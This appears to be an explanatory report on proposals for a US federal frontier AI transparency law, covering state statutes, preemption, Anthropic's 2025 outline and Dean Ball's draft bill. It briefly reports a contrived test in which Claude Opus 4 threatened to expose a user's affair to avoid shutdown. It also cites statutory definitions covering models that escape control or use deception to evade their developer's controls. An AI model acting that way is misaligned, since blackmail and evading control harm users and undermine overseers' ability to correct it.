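# Industry and Think-Tank Proposals for a Federal Frontier AI Transparency Law

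## Safety frameworks, system cards and federal preemption

A frontier AI transparency law requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to disclose how they assess and reduce the severe risks of those models. Statutes usually call these companies frontier developers and identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, but Congress has not. Since July 2025, AI companies, investors and policy writers have published proposals for a federal law. Anyone drafting one has to decide what developers must disclose and what happens to existing state laws.

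### What developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. The developer usually names the dangers it will watch for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each at the level of capability where the danger becomes serious. It then tests its models against those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before releasing the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a framework shortly before California's law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also covers how the company protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that a thief would need to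 run the model.

The state statutes call the document a "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for federal legislation calls it a "secure development framework".

A system card covers a single model. The developer publishes it at release to summarise how it tested the model, what it found and concluded, and which safeguards apply. The framework sets out what the company has undertaken to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

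Developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them to. Anthropic has had a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 and issues system cards with its new models. Google and OpenAI also have frameworks. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares those commitments with six state bills, a European code of practice and Anthropic's July 2025 proposal. Four obligations appear in all nine: write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess each model's risks, and reduce the risks found.

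California's legislature explained in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), why it turned a voluntary practice into law. It wrote that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Anthropic also argues that a legal duty stops a company from quietly dropping its commitments later, when models are more capable or competition is fiercer.

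SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. The law leaves the developer to set the thresholds and choose the safeguards, but the state can penalise it for failing to follow its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this arrangement on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical expertise while government bodies can check their claims.

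The duty is therefore only as strict as the promises a developer chooses to make. Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further. On a plain reading of SB 53, the penalty for breaking a framework applies only to the Frontier Compliance Framework, although the statute also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

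### The three state frontier laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on changes. The resulting amendments of March 2026 aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three laws to require an independent audit.

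The statutes share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

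The final texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show that the main differences are elsewhere.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
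| What developers must publish | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Ownership and contact details filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent risk |
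| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

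The transparency report in the second row is, in practice, a system card. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Under all three statutes, developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains this information. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

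Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send it regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Critical safety incidents, which are defined narrowly, must also be reported to a state agency. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls is the only kind of incident that counts without actual harm, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

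The Illinois audit examines whether the developer has substantially met its framework, reporting and disclosure duties and whether its internal controls work. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, but the act does not require the auditor to test the models. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

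Other states may follow Illinois. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included outside evaluation, but legislators removed it. In July 2026, a New York State Assembly member proposed adding yearly third-party verification to the RAISE Act, and the bill went to committee (New York State Assembly, 2026). California has so far kept audits voluntary, but in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on making independent verification mandatory, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

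### How preemption works

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when a state statute conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two ways this can happen.

Express preemption occurs when Congress includes a clause in a statute that explicitly displaces state law. In litigation, courts must then determine how far the clause reaches by identifying the subject that Congress took away from the states, as the Supreme Court put it in a 2013 case quoted in Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017). The clause's wording can decide whether a state law survives. For example, if a clause displaced state rules on "training" AI models, a state rule on selling access to them might stand.

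Implied preemption can occur even when the statute is silent, if its structure and purpose show that Congress meant to displace state law. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it has left the states no room. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. One such obstacle that matters a good deal for AI is a conflict with Congress's goal of setting a regulatory ceiling, which *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), the updated edition of the same primer, lists among the grounds for displacing a state law.

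A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter standards, while a federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Congress can create a floor by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which exempts some state laws from preemption, in this case the stricter ones (Duke University, 2022). A savings clause can also exempt only a particular kind of law, such as state common-law injury claims, while the state's other rules are preempted. Congress can also add a sunset clause, which ends the preemption on a fixed date.

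Suppose a federal law requires every large frontier developer to publish an annual report on its risk testing. One state also requires an outside auditor to check that report. Harbor AI, a hypothetical developer, does business in that state.

If the federal law is a floor, Harbor AI must publish the report and hire the auditor, and the state's attorney general can sue if it skips the audit. If the federal law is a ceiling, Harbor AI only has to publish the report. The audit requirement stays in the state code, but the attorney general cannot enforce it, so the state's residents have to rely on the company's own account unless Congress adds an audit to the federal law. The state's general law against fraud would still apply to Harbor AI if a savings clause preserved it.

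If Congress instead passed the reporting duty and wrote nothing about state law, Harbor AI could still go to court. Because it can comply with both laws, it would probably have to argue that Congress wanted a single national system and that the audit obstructs it. The outcome would be hard to predict, which is one reason companies and states care about the exact wording of a preemption clause.

A moratorium bars state laws for a set period and need not replace them with a federal standard. One example is the ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

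States can also defer to federal rules without being preempted. California's and New York's laws let a state office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and developers may then follow the federal rule instead. New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois goes further by letting compliance with a designated federal standard satisfy its whole act. That standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's, so a federal law limited to disclosure would not qualify.

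### Why companies and states want different things

A single national rule appeals to developers mostly because it would lower costs and make requirements consistent. From January 2027, a company that discovers a critical safety incident will have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California, through three separate reporting systems. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident, while Illinois's runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. One safety framework can probably serve all three states, since they share much of the wording, but the remaining differences add expense, which could grow. New York's pending verification bill would, from 2029, accept only verifiers accredited by a state office. Illinois has no accreditation scheme, so an auditor that a developer uses there might not qualify in New York. Levi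 and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, call the result an "emerging patchwork". Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wants a federal framework for consistency across the country.

States with stricter laws than their neighbours see the same differences as protections they could lose. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists what the RAISE Act adds to California's law, including the 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and a dedicated office that developers pay for. A federal ceiling set at California's level would remove these additions and the Illinois audit. CSIS suggests that Congress learn from the states, which it describes as test beds where the most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones became law.

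State officials do not necessarily oppose a national law. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed its absence on special interests that profit from having no regulation.

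## Anthropic's July 2025 transparency framework

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published in July 2025, is a two-page outline that a legislature could turn into a frontier AI transparency law. Many of its provisions are a sentence or less. Anthropic's July 7 blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), explains the reasoning behind the outline and suggests some figures that it lacks.

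### Origin in the moratorium debate

The proposal grew out of a guest essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the New York Times on June 5, 2025. By then, the House had passed the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium, and the Senate was considering it. Senate Republicans had turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because Senate rules allow only budgetary matters in that kind of bill.

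According to *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025), Amodei opposed the moratorium but sympathized with the worry behind it that inconsistent state laws could burden companies or weaken the United States against China. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology moving this quickly, and he objected that the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act and no national policy as a backstop."

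Amodei asked the White House and Congress for a transparency standard requiring developers of the most capable models to publish on their websites how they test for severe risks and what they do about them before release. As evidence of the need, he described a recent test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a user's affair when it faced being shut down. Anthropic had contrived the scenario to get early warning of bad behaviour, and he compared it to testing an aeroplane in a wind tunnel. He also cited Google's report that its Gemini model was close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks. The leading companies already published safety policies voluntarily, but Amodei argued that their incentives to do so might change as models became more complex.

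According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei's June 2025 essay also suggested that states could pass narrow disclosure rules as a stopgap. These rules would defer to a later federal standard, which could preempt them once Congress enacted it.

Anthropic had already argued for disclosure in its response to a California working group's report on frontier AI, where it called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology. On June 25, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, told a House committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to get safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). The Senate then voted down the moratorium (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), and Anthropic published its outline the following week.

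### Which companies and which risks

The outline would apply to companies developing frontier models. A legislature would identify them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue, and research and development spending. Start-ups and very small companies would be exempt. The blog post gives two example thresholds that Anthropic had discussed internally: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research and development or capital spending. Anthropic asked start-ups for their views on the thresholds, which it wanted lawmakers to review periodically.

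The spending test matters most for young companies that spend heavily and sell little. It would cover a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product, which would fall below any revenue threshold. Most of SB 53's duties would not apply to that laboratory because they are reserved for developers above a revenue threshold. Anthropic's example revenue threshold is also lower, at a fifth of California's $500 million. The federal law would reach more companies than the state laws do if meeting either of Anthropic's example thresholds were enough, but it could reach fewer if a company had to meet several thresholds at once.

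Performance on evaluations is the unusual item in Anthropic's list, since the state laws rely on computing power and revenue. A law that used it could cover a very capable model that was cheap to train. But a legislature would have to choose the evaluations, and the blog post warns that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as well as significant harm from a model that acts autonomously in ways its developers and users did not intend. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for either kind of harm, whereas the state laws set both minimums. Developers would have to address only "unreasonable" catastrophic risks, a word the outline does not define.

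The framework has no separate category for cyberattacks. Breaking into a computer network could count as autonomous harm if a model did it against the wishes of everyone involved, but not if a criminal used the model to do it, because the model would then be doing what its user wanted. The omission is surprising because Amodei had used Gemini's growing cyber capabilities as an argument for disclosure only a month earlier. The blog post introduces the two kinds of harm as risks that a safety framework "must include", which a legislature could read as a minimum, while the outline presents them as the full definition.

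### What developers must write and publish

Covered companies would have to develop and follow a safety framework before deploying a model. It would have to meet seven minimum standards:

1. Identify the models it applies to.
2. Describe how the company plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability evaluations and mitigations.
3. Explain how the company can modify the framework.
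4. Name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying it out.
5. Describe how employees can raise concerns and how the company protects them from retaliation.
6. Require the company to confirm separately, before deploying a frontier model, that it has implemented the framework.
7. Keep copies of the framework and its updates for at least five years.

Only the second standard addresses the danger itself, and it lets the developer choose the tests and safeguards. SB 53's ten required topics are more specific. Anthropic's list omits capability thresholds, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. The last omission could matter a good deal, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing anything, and most of the duties in the outline take effect when a model is deployed.

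The other six standards are mostly about accountability. Naming a responsible officer, for example, gives investigators someone to question about what the company knew. The separate confirmation before deployment should force that officer to check first, although Anthropic did not specify who receives it.

Developers would also have to publish three things on their own public websites: their current safety framework; a system card or similar document whenever they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an existing one; and a certification that they are complying with their framework, with a description of any mitigations it required. No government office would receive a fuller version.

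Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. They would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction in the public version. "Confidential business information" is a broad category that the state laws do not include in their lists of permitted redactions. A developer might use it to withhold a test result that would show competitors how capable its next model will be. The outline requires the company to keep old copies of its framework but does not specify whether those copies must be unredacted or give anyone a right to inspect them.

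### Enforcement and omissions

The proposal covers enforcement in three lines. The law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would first have 30 days to correct them.

Anthropic left the size of the penalties to legislators. It also left out several powers and duties that later appeared in state laws or in federal proposals:

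- **Incident reporting.** If someone stole a developer's model weights and people died as a result, the company would not have to tell the government or the public.
- **Outside audits.** The developer tests its own models and certifies its own compliance. Nobody else checks either one.
- **A power to stop a release.** Suppose a developer's tests found that a model could help with a biological weapon. The government could not block the release under this law. It could only penalise the company afterwards if it had broken its framework or misled the public.

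The outline has no preemption clause either. One likely reason is that Anthropic offered it for use at the federal, state or international level, and a state legislature cannot displace the laws of other states. If Congress enacted the outline word for word, a developer's duties to report incidents to California and hire an auditor for Illinois would probably survive, because it could obey the federal and state laws at once.

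The July text would therefore work more like a minimum standard that states could exceed than a limit on what they could require. This is in tension with Amodei's essay, in which state rules would give way once Congress acted. A federal bill could combine the outline's disclosure duties with either approach.

### A false certification

The enforcement provisions are so short that an example helps to show what they would do. Suppose Congress has enacted the outline unchanged and it covers Harbor AI, the hypothetical developer from the earlier example. In its safety framework, Harbor promises that before every release, specialists will test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Harbor then releases a model on its launch date even though the specialists have not started testing. The system card describes the tests Harbor did run, and Harbor's responsible officer certifies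 that the company has complied with its framework.

Harbor has probably broken the law twice. It skipped a test included in the framework it had a duty to follow, and it published a false certificate. If the officer knew about the missing test, the certificate was intentionally false. If the officer assumed the test had been done, the attorney general would have to argue that the certificate was materially misleading. Harbor might answer that a misleading statement must also be intentional to break the law. The blog post gives this defence some support, because Anthropic wrote there that it wanted enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct". The outline's wording allows either reading.

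All of this matters only if someone notices that a test is missing. A careful reader might notice by comparing the framework with the system card, unless Harbor has redacted that part. Otherwise, an employee will probably have to reveal it. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it proposed the ban on false statements. In its blog post, Anthropic argues that making it clearly illegal to lie about compliance would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply.

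The outline gives only the attorney general the power to act, presumably meaning the US Attorney General in a federal law and the state's attorney general in a state law. It gives Harbor's users and competitors no right to sue.

Harbor then has 30 days to fix the violation. Anthropic did not specify when the period starts, what counts as a fix or whether a fix cancels the penalty. Typically, the attorney general notifies the company and drops the matter if the company fixes the problem in time. Under such an arrangement, Harbor could run the test, publish the results, issue an accurate certificate and pay nothing, even though the public had been using an untested model for as long as the attorney general took to find out.

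Harbor might also try the easier fix of correcting the certificate and admitting that it skipped the test. The statement would then be true, but nobody would know whether the model was dangerous. A court would have to decide whether the correction cured the failure to follow the framework as well as the false statement. If Harbor ran the test late and found a serious danger, its framework might require it to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The attorney general could seek penalties if Harbor refused, but the outline provides no power to order the model off the market.

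A legislature could fix some of these problems by denying the cure period to companies that lied deliberately, or by requiring them to complete any missing test. Anthropic's version makes no such exception.

Now suppose that a week before the launch, Harbor uses its own amendment procedure to delete the promise to run the biological test from its framework, and posts the new version. It then releases the same untested model and certifies that it has complied. This time the certificate is true, because Harbor has done everything its framework requires. The attorney general has no obvious case, so the cure period never starts.

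Harbor would have to amend its framework before issuing the certificate. Otherwise, the certificate would still have been false when the officer signed it. Harbor would also have to follow its own rules for amendments. If those rules required board approval and the board never voted, the attorney general could argue that the old promise still applied. But the outline places no conditions on those rules, so a company could allow its chief executive to change the framework overnight without giving a reason. SB 53 later required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, which makes a weakened promise easier to spot but does not forbid it.

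Actual disputes have been harder to classify because the two sides disagreed about what the framework had promised. Google's safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Writing about a similar dispute, Model Republic noted that no independent body could settle such questions before a model's release. Anthropic's outline would not have created such a body. An attorney general could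 bring a case afterwards, but would have to show that the company's reading of its own framework was misleading.

### Reactions in 2025

The outline attracted little public discussion. Axios (2025) described transparency as a "light-touch" approach and noted that the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules. It wondered how many ideas from AI companies would reach the administration's forthcoming AI action plan. Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) found the proposal "very light on detail" but recognised that this was deliberate. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, thought the thresholds would create a "regulatory moat" around the largest developers.

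Amodei's essay had already drawn a similar accusation in June. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that regulation would protect Anthropic from competition at the expense of innovation and consumers. This suspicion is reasonable when an established company asks for rules, but it fits the July text poorly because the duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, while small companies would be exempt. A start-up would face the duties only once it grew past the threshold, and by then publishing a framework and a system card should cost little compared with training the model. The objection would be stronger if legislators later lowered the thresholds or added expensive requirements.

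The experts Reason quoted were mainly worried about state laws. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and could make models harder to understand, but he called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the real choice was between a federal floor limited to transparency and intrusive state laws with audits, liability and criminal penalties. However, a federal floor alone would still allow stricter state laws, so Congress would also have to set a ceiling to prevent them.

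Members of Congress seem to have said almost nothing publicly about the text of the July proposal. Some had earlier used Amodei's essay to oppose the AI moratorium. A page on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quoted him alongside groups such as the Teamsters and the National Conference of State Legislatures. The quotation includes his criticism of the moratorium but ends before his proposal for a federal standard, which was evidently less useful to the moratorium's opponents in June 2025.

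### The December call for a federal standard

Anthropic had more immediate success in California. In September, according to KQED, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed an earlier attempt to regulate the industry. On December 19, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic renewed its call for a federal standard.

The December post largely repeats the July proposal, with a public safety framework, system cards, flexible standards and an exemption for smaller developers. It strengthens whistleblower protection by proposing that the law itself forbid companies from punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. The July proposal only required developers to describe how they protected employees from retaliation.

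Anthropic also praised SB 53 for its incident reporting, but did not add incident reporting to its list of federal requirements. The omission may have been deliberate, or an oversight in a short summary. If a federal law built on that list displaced state rules, developers would no longer have to report incidents to anyone. Otherwise, California would continue to receive reports. Anthropic did not say whether it wanted the federal law to displace state rules.

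### Objections and Anthropic's reply

Critics of self-certification object that a company has an incentive to present its own conduct favourably. Anthropic's proposal relies on civil penalties and whistleblowers to deal with outright lies. It does much less about selective disclosure, since a system card can be accurate and still leave out tests that a sceptical outsider would have wanted. Amodei acknowledged a version of this problem in a September 2026 essay arguing for outside evaluators inside AI companies. He wrote that Anthropic's risk reports and system cards ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a long document can be incomplete. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed security breaches by their models in the summer of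 2026, Representative Lori Trahan also complained that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," CFO Dive reported.

Redactions make the problem worse. Readers would see that something was missing and get a brief explanation, but they could not judge whether the explanation was honest. A regulator or auditor with access to the full document could, but Anthropic's outline provides for neither. Some material clearly has to be kept from the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from regulators and auditors too.

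The third objection is that the law would mostly require companies to do what they were already doing. Anthropic did not dispute this, and its blog post compared the required safety framework to policies that the company and its main rivals already had. But Anthropic argued that a law would ensure that the disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful." Amodei had argued more bluntly in June that "we don't rely on hope in other vital sectors."

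This answer is good but incomplete. A company under commercial pressure could no longer stop publishing system cards, and a developer that had never written a safety framework would have to write one. But the law would preserve only the duty to publish a framework, not its contents, so a company could keep publishing while promising less each year, as Harbor's amendment shows. Readers might notice and complain, and Anthropic was relying partly on such pressure when it wrote that transparency would help the public distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones.

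Anthropic also presented the proposal as a first step. Agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop, and in the meantime disclosures would give policymakers evidence about whether they needed to regulate further. By June 2026, the company was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient."

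## Dean Ball's draft statute and Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap

Anthropic's July 2025 outline left open what would happen to state laws. Two proposals later that year would have Congress limit what states could require of AI developers, while requiring some disclosure at the federal level. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently left the White House, published a complete bill in early October, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, followed on December 17 with a nine-point roadmap for federal legislation. Ball's bill would make the developers that spend the most explain how they handle severe risks, whereas the roadmap would have developers publish little more than a product description.

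### Ball's position and interests

Ball had previously opposed state regulation of AI development. In 2024, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to test their models for safety and made them liable for harms. He also co-wrote a federal bill to forbid states from passing similar laws, which his co-author described in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World. But newer models impressed him, and in 2025 he supported SB 53.

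According to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, Ball advised the White House on AI from April to August 2025 and was the primary author of its AI Action Plan, which pushes against state AI laws. When he published his bill, he worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. The think tank later announced, in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), that he would start at OpenAI on July 6, 2026. His team's work there includes proposals for legislation.

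Revolving Door Project points out that preemption is one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. Ball's bill would also have suited OpenAI because, by his account, the company was then the only developer publishing one of the two documents the bill requires. However, he wrote the bill nine months before he joined OpenAI and had been arguing for preemption since at least 2024.

### Two disclosure duties

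Ball presented the bill as a bargain in his essay *Be It Enacted*. Large developers would tell the public how they build their systems and manage the risks, and states would refrain from several kinds of AI regulation for three years. People harmed by AI could still sue under judge-made common law. Ball thought this made new liability laws unnecessary for now, because he did not expect AI companies to enjoy the broad immunity that Section 230 has given internet services.

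Under the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, judges in such cases should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control over it. A company that lets anyone download a model, for instance, has little control over what others do with their copies. The provision creates no presumption for or against liability, so a judge could give these facts little weight.

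The first disclosure duty would require a developer to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 36 months. Ball's essay describes this as a test of annual spending, but the bill adds the three years together, so an average of about $333 million a year would be enough. Anthropic's example threshold was $1 billion in a single year.

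The framework would have to cover twelve topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company will act, the conditions under which it will stop training or deploying a model, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. The company would also have to explain who can authorise a training run and how far outsiders could reproduce its test results. Anthropic's outline, by comparison, has seven minimum standards.

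Ball's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries (twice California's figure) or more than $1 billion in damage. It includes any cyberattack on that scale, so it would cover a criminal using a model to attack a power grid. Anthropic's definition did not make clear whether such an attack would count.

In other respects the bill is weaker than SB 53:

- **No system card.** A developer would have to describe its testing methods in its framework, but it could release a new model without publishing the results.
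- **No incident reports to government.** Ball defines critical safety incidents broadly, and even includes the first time a model crosses a dangerous threshold. But the bill only requires a developer to describe in its framework how it would handle and report them.
- **No express duty to follow the framework.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law, could still argue that a company deceived the public by publishing a promise and breaking it.

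Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the bill's requirements were slightly stronger than those of existing state transparency laws. This seems right for the framework's contents but wrong for the law as a whole.

The second duty concerns the model specification, or model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how it wants its model to behave in ordinary use. It might state that a chatbot must never give instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever a user or business customer tells it. Ball's bill would require the document to identify such fixed rules, describe how the model handles sensitive subjects, and explain whose instructions prevail when they conflict. The developer would also have to explain how it uses the specification in training and keep every old version online with the reasons for each change.

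An annex on children would describe what the developer does to protect them from sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and unlawful contact, how it checks ages, and what its tests found. Ball thought these issues worried American families most. The bill does not require particular protections, so a company could comply by disclosing that it has no parental controls.

This duty would apply to developers averaging at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, if minors might foreseeably use their products. It would also apply to anyone who makes a language model designed primarily for children, regardless of how many people use it.

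Ball chose separate triggers because some companies pose one kind of risk and not the other. He cited Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that was spending heavily on research but planned to release nothing until it had built "superintelligence". He thought the public should know how such a company was approaching the dangers, but it had no product whose behaviour it could specify. Character.AI, by contrast, made popular companion chatbots and probably had enough users to need a model specification, but Ball doubted that it spent enough on research to need a safety framework. The few companies that met both tests would publish both documents.

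Ball's spending threshold, like Anthropic's example, could cover a laboratory with no revenue, but outsiders can't easily observe spending. A company that newly crosses Ball's threshold would have 120 days to publish, counted from when the spending appears in its audited accounts. Private companies rarely publish their accounts, so the FTC might have to request them.

The FTC could seek civil penalties and court orders. Developers acting in good faith would have 30 days to correct minor or technical defects. This is much narrower than Anthropic's cure period, which covers any violation. Harbor AI, the hypothetical company that skipped its biological weapons test, would struggle to argue that this was a technical defect. It would have a better defence in arguing that Ball's bill never expressly required it to keep its promise.

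### The three-year learning period

For three years after enactment, the bill would bar states from imposing certain obligations on AI developers. The bar covers four subjects:

- **Algorithmic pricing**, where an AI system sets or recommends prices.
- **Algorithmic discrimination** in areas such as employment, housing and credit.
- **Disclosure mandates**, including rules that require companies to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments.
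- **Mental health**, including compulsive use and the risk of self-harm.

Even in these subjects, states would lose only the power to regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release their models. They could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI. In Ball's examples, a state could decide how mental health professionals use it or ban certain uses in schools. Consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and criminal laws that apply to everyone would still apply to AI companies.

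The line between building a model and offering it to the public is not always clear. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and a company called Harbor AI trains its own model and runs its own chatbot. Harbor is then both a developer and, in the bill's terms, a deployer. The bill would block the state from ordering Harbor to retrain the model. But if the state only required Harbor's app to display the crisis line's number, the state could argue that it was regulating a deployer, and its law would probably survive.

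Laws that apply to everyone can be hard to identify too. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), Bullock cites a Tennessee statute that forbids anyone to use any technology to copy a musician's voice without permission. The statute does not single out AI, but the legislature passed it because of AI. He expects courts to disagree about such cases if Congress enacts an exception of this kind.

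Surprisingly, none of the four subjects on Ball's list clearly covers a state law that requires developers to install particular safeguards, obtain a licence or pass a safety test before release. SB 1047, which Ball fought in 2024, was largely a bill of this kind. A court might treat parts of it as a disclosure mandate, but its testing and liability rules would be hard to fit under that heading.

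The bill also does not make clear whether the bar would apply to laws that states have already passed. Ball's essay describes a period in which states may not enact covered laws, which suggests that older ones would remain in force. The bill, however, would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations", and it does not define "new". If the word means obligations created after the federal law, existing statutes would remain in force. If it means obligations that developers would not have had without AI-specific legislation, states would have to stop enforcing their existing disclosure rules.

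A reply to readers beneath the essay, evidently from Ball, favours the broader reading. It defends replacing state disclosure rules because conflicting mandates would be "suboptimal", and adds that a federal law preempts state laws on the same topic by default. The last claim overstates the doctrine, since a shared topic is not enough for implied preemption. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a date to Ball's clause.

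The bar on state laws would end after three years, but the federal disclosure duties would remain. States could then probably add their own requirements in the four subjects on top of the federal ones.

### Preempting before there is a policy

In his essay, Ball acknowledged the main weakness of his proposal, describing preemption as "seeking the destination without the travel". He credited Bullock with the observation that preemption works best where people broadly agree on how to regulate something, and he conceded that no such agreement exists for AI.

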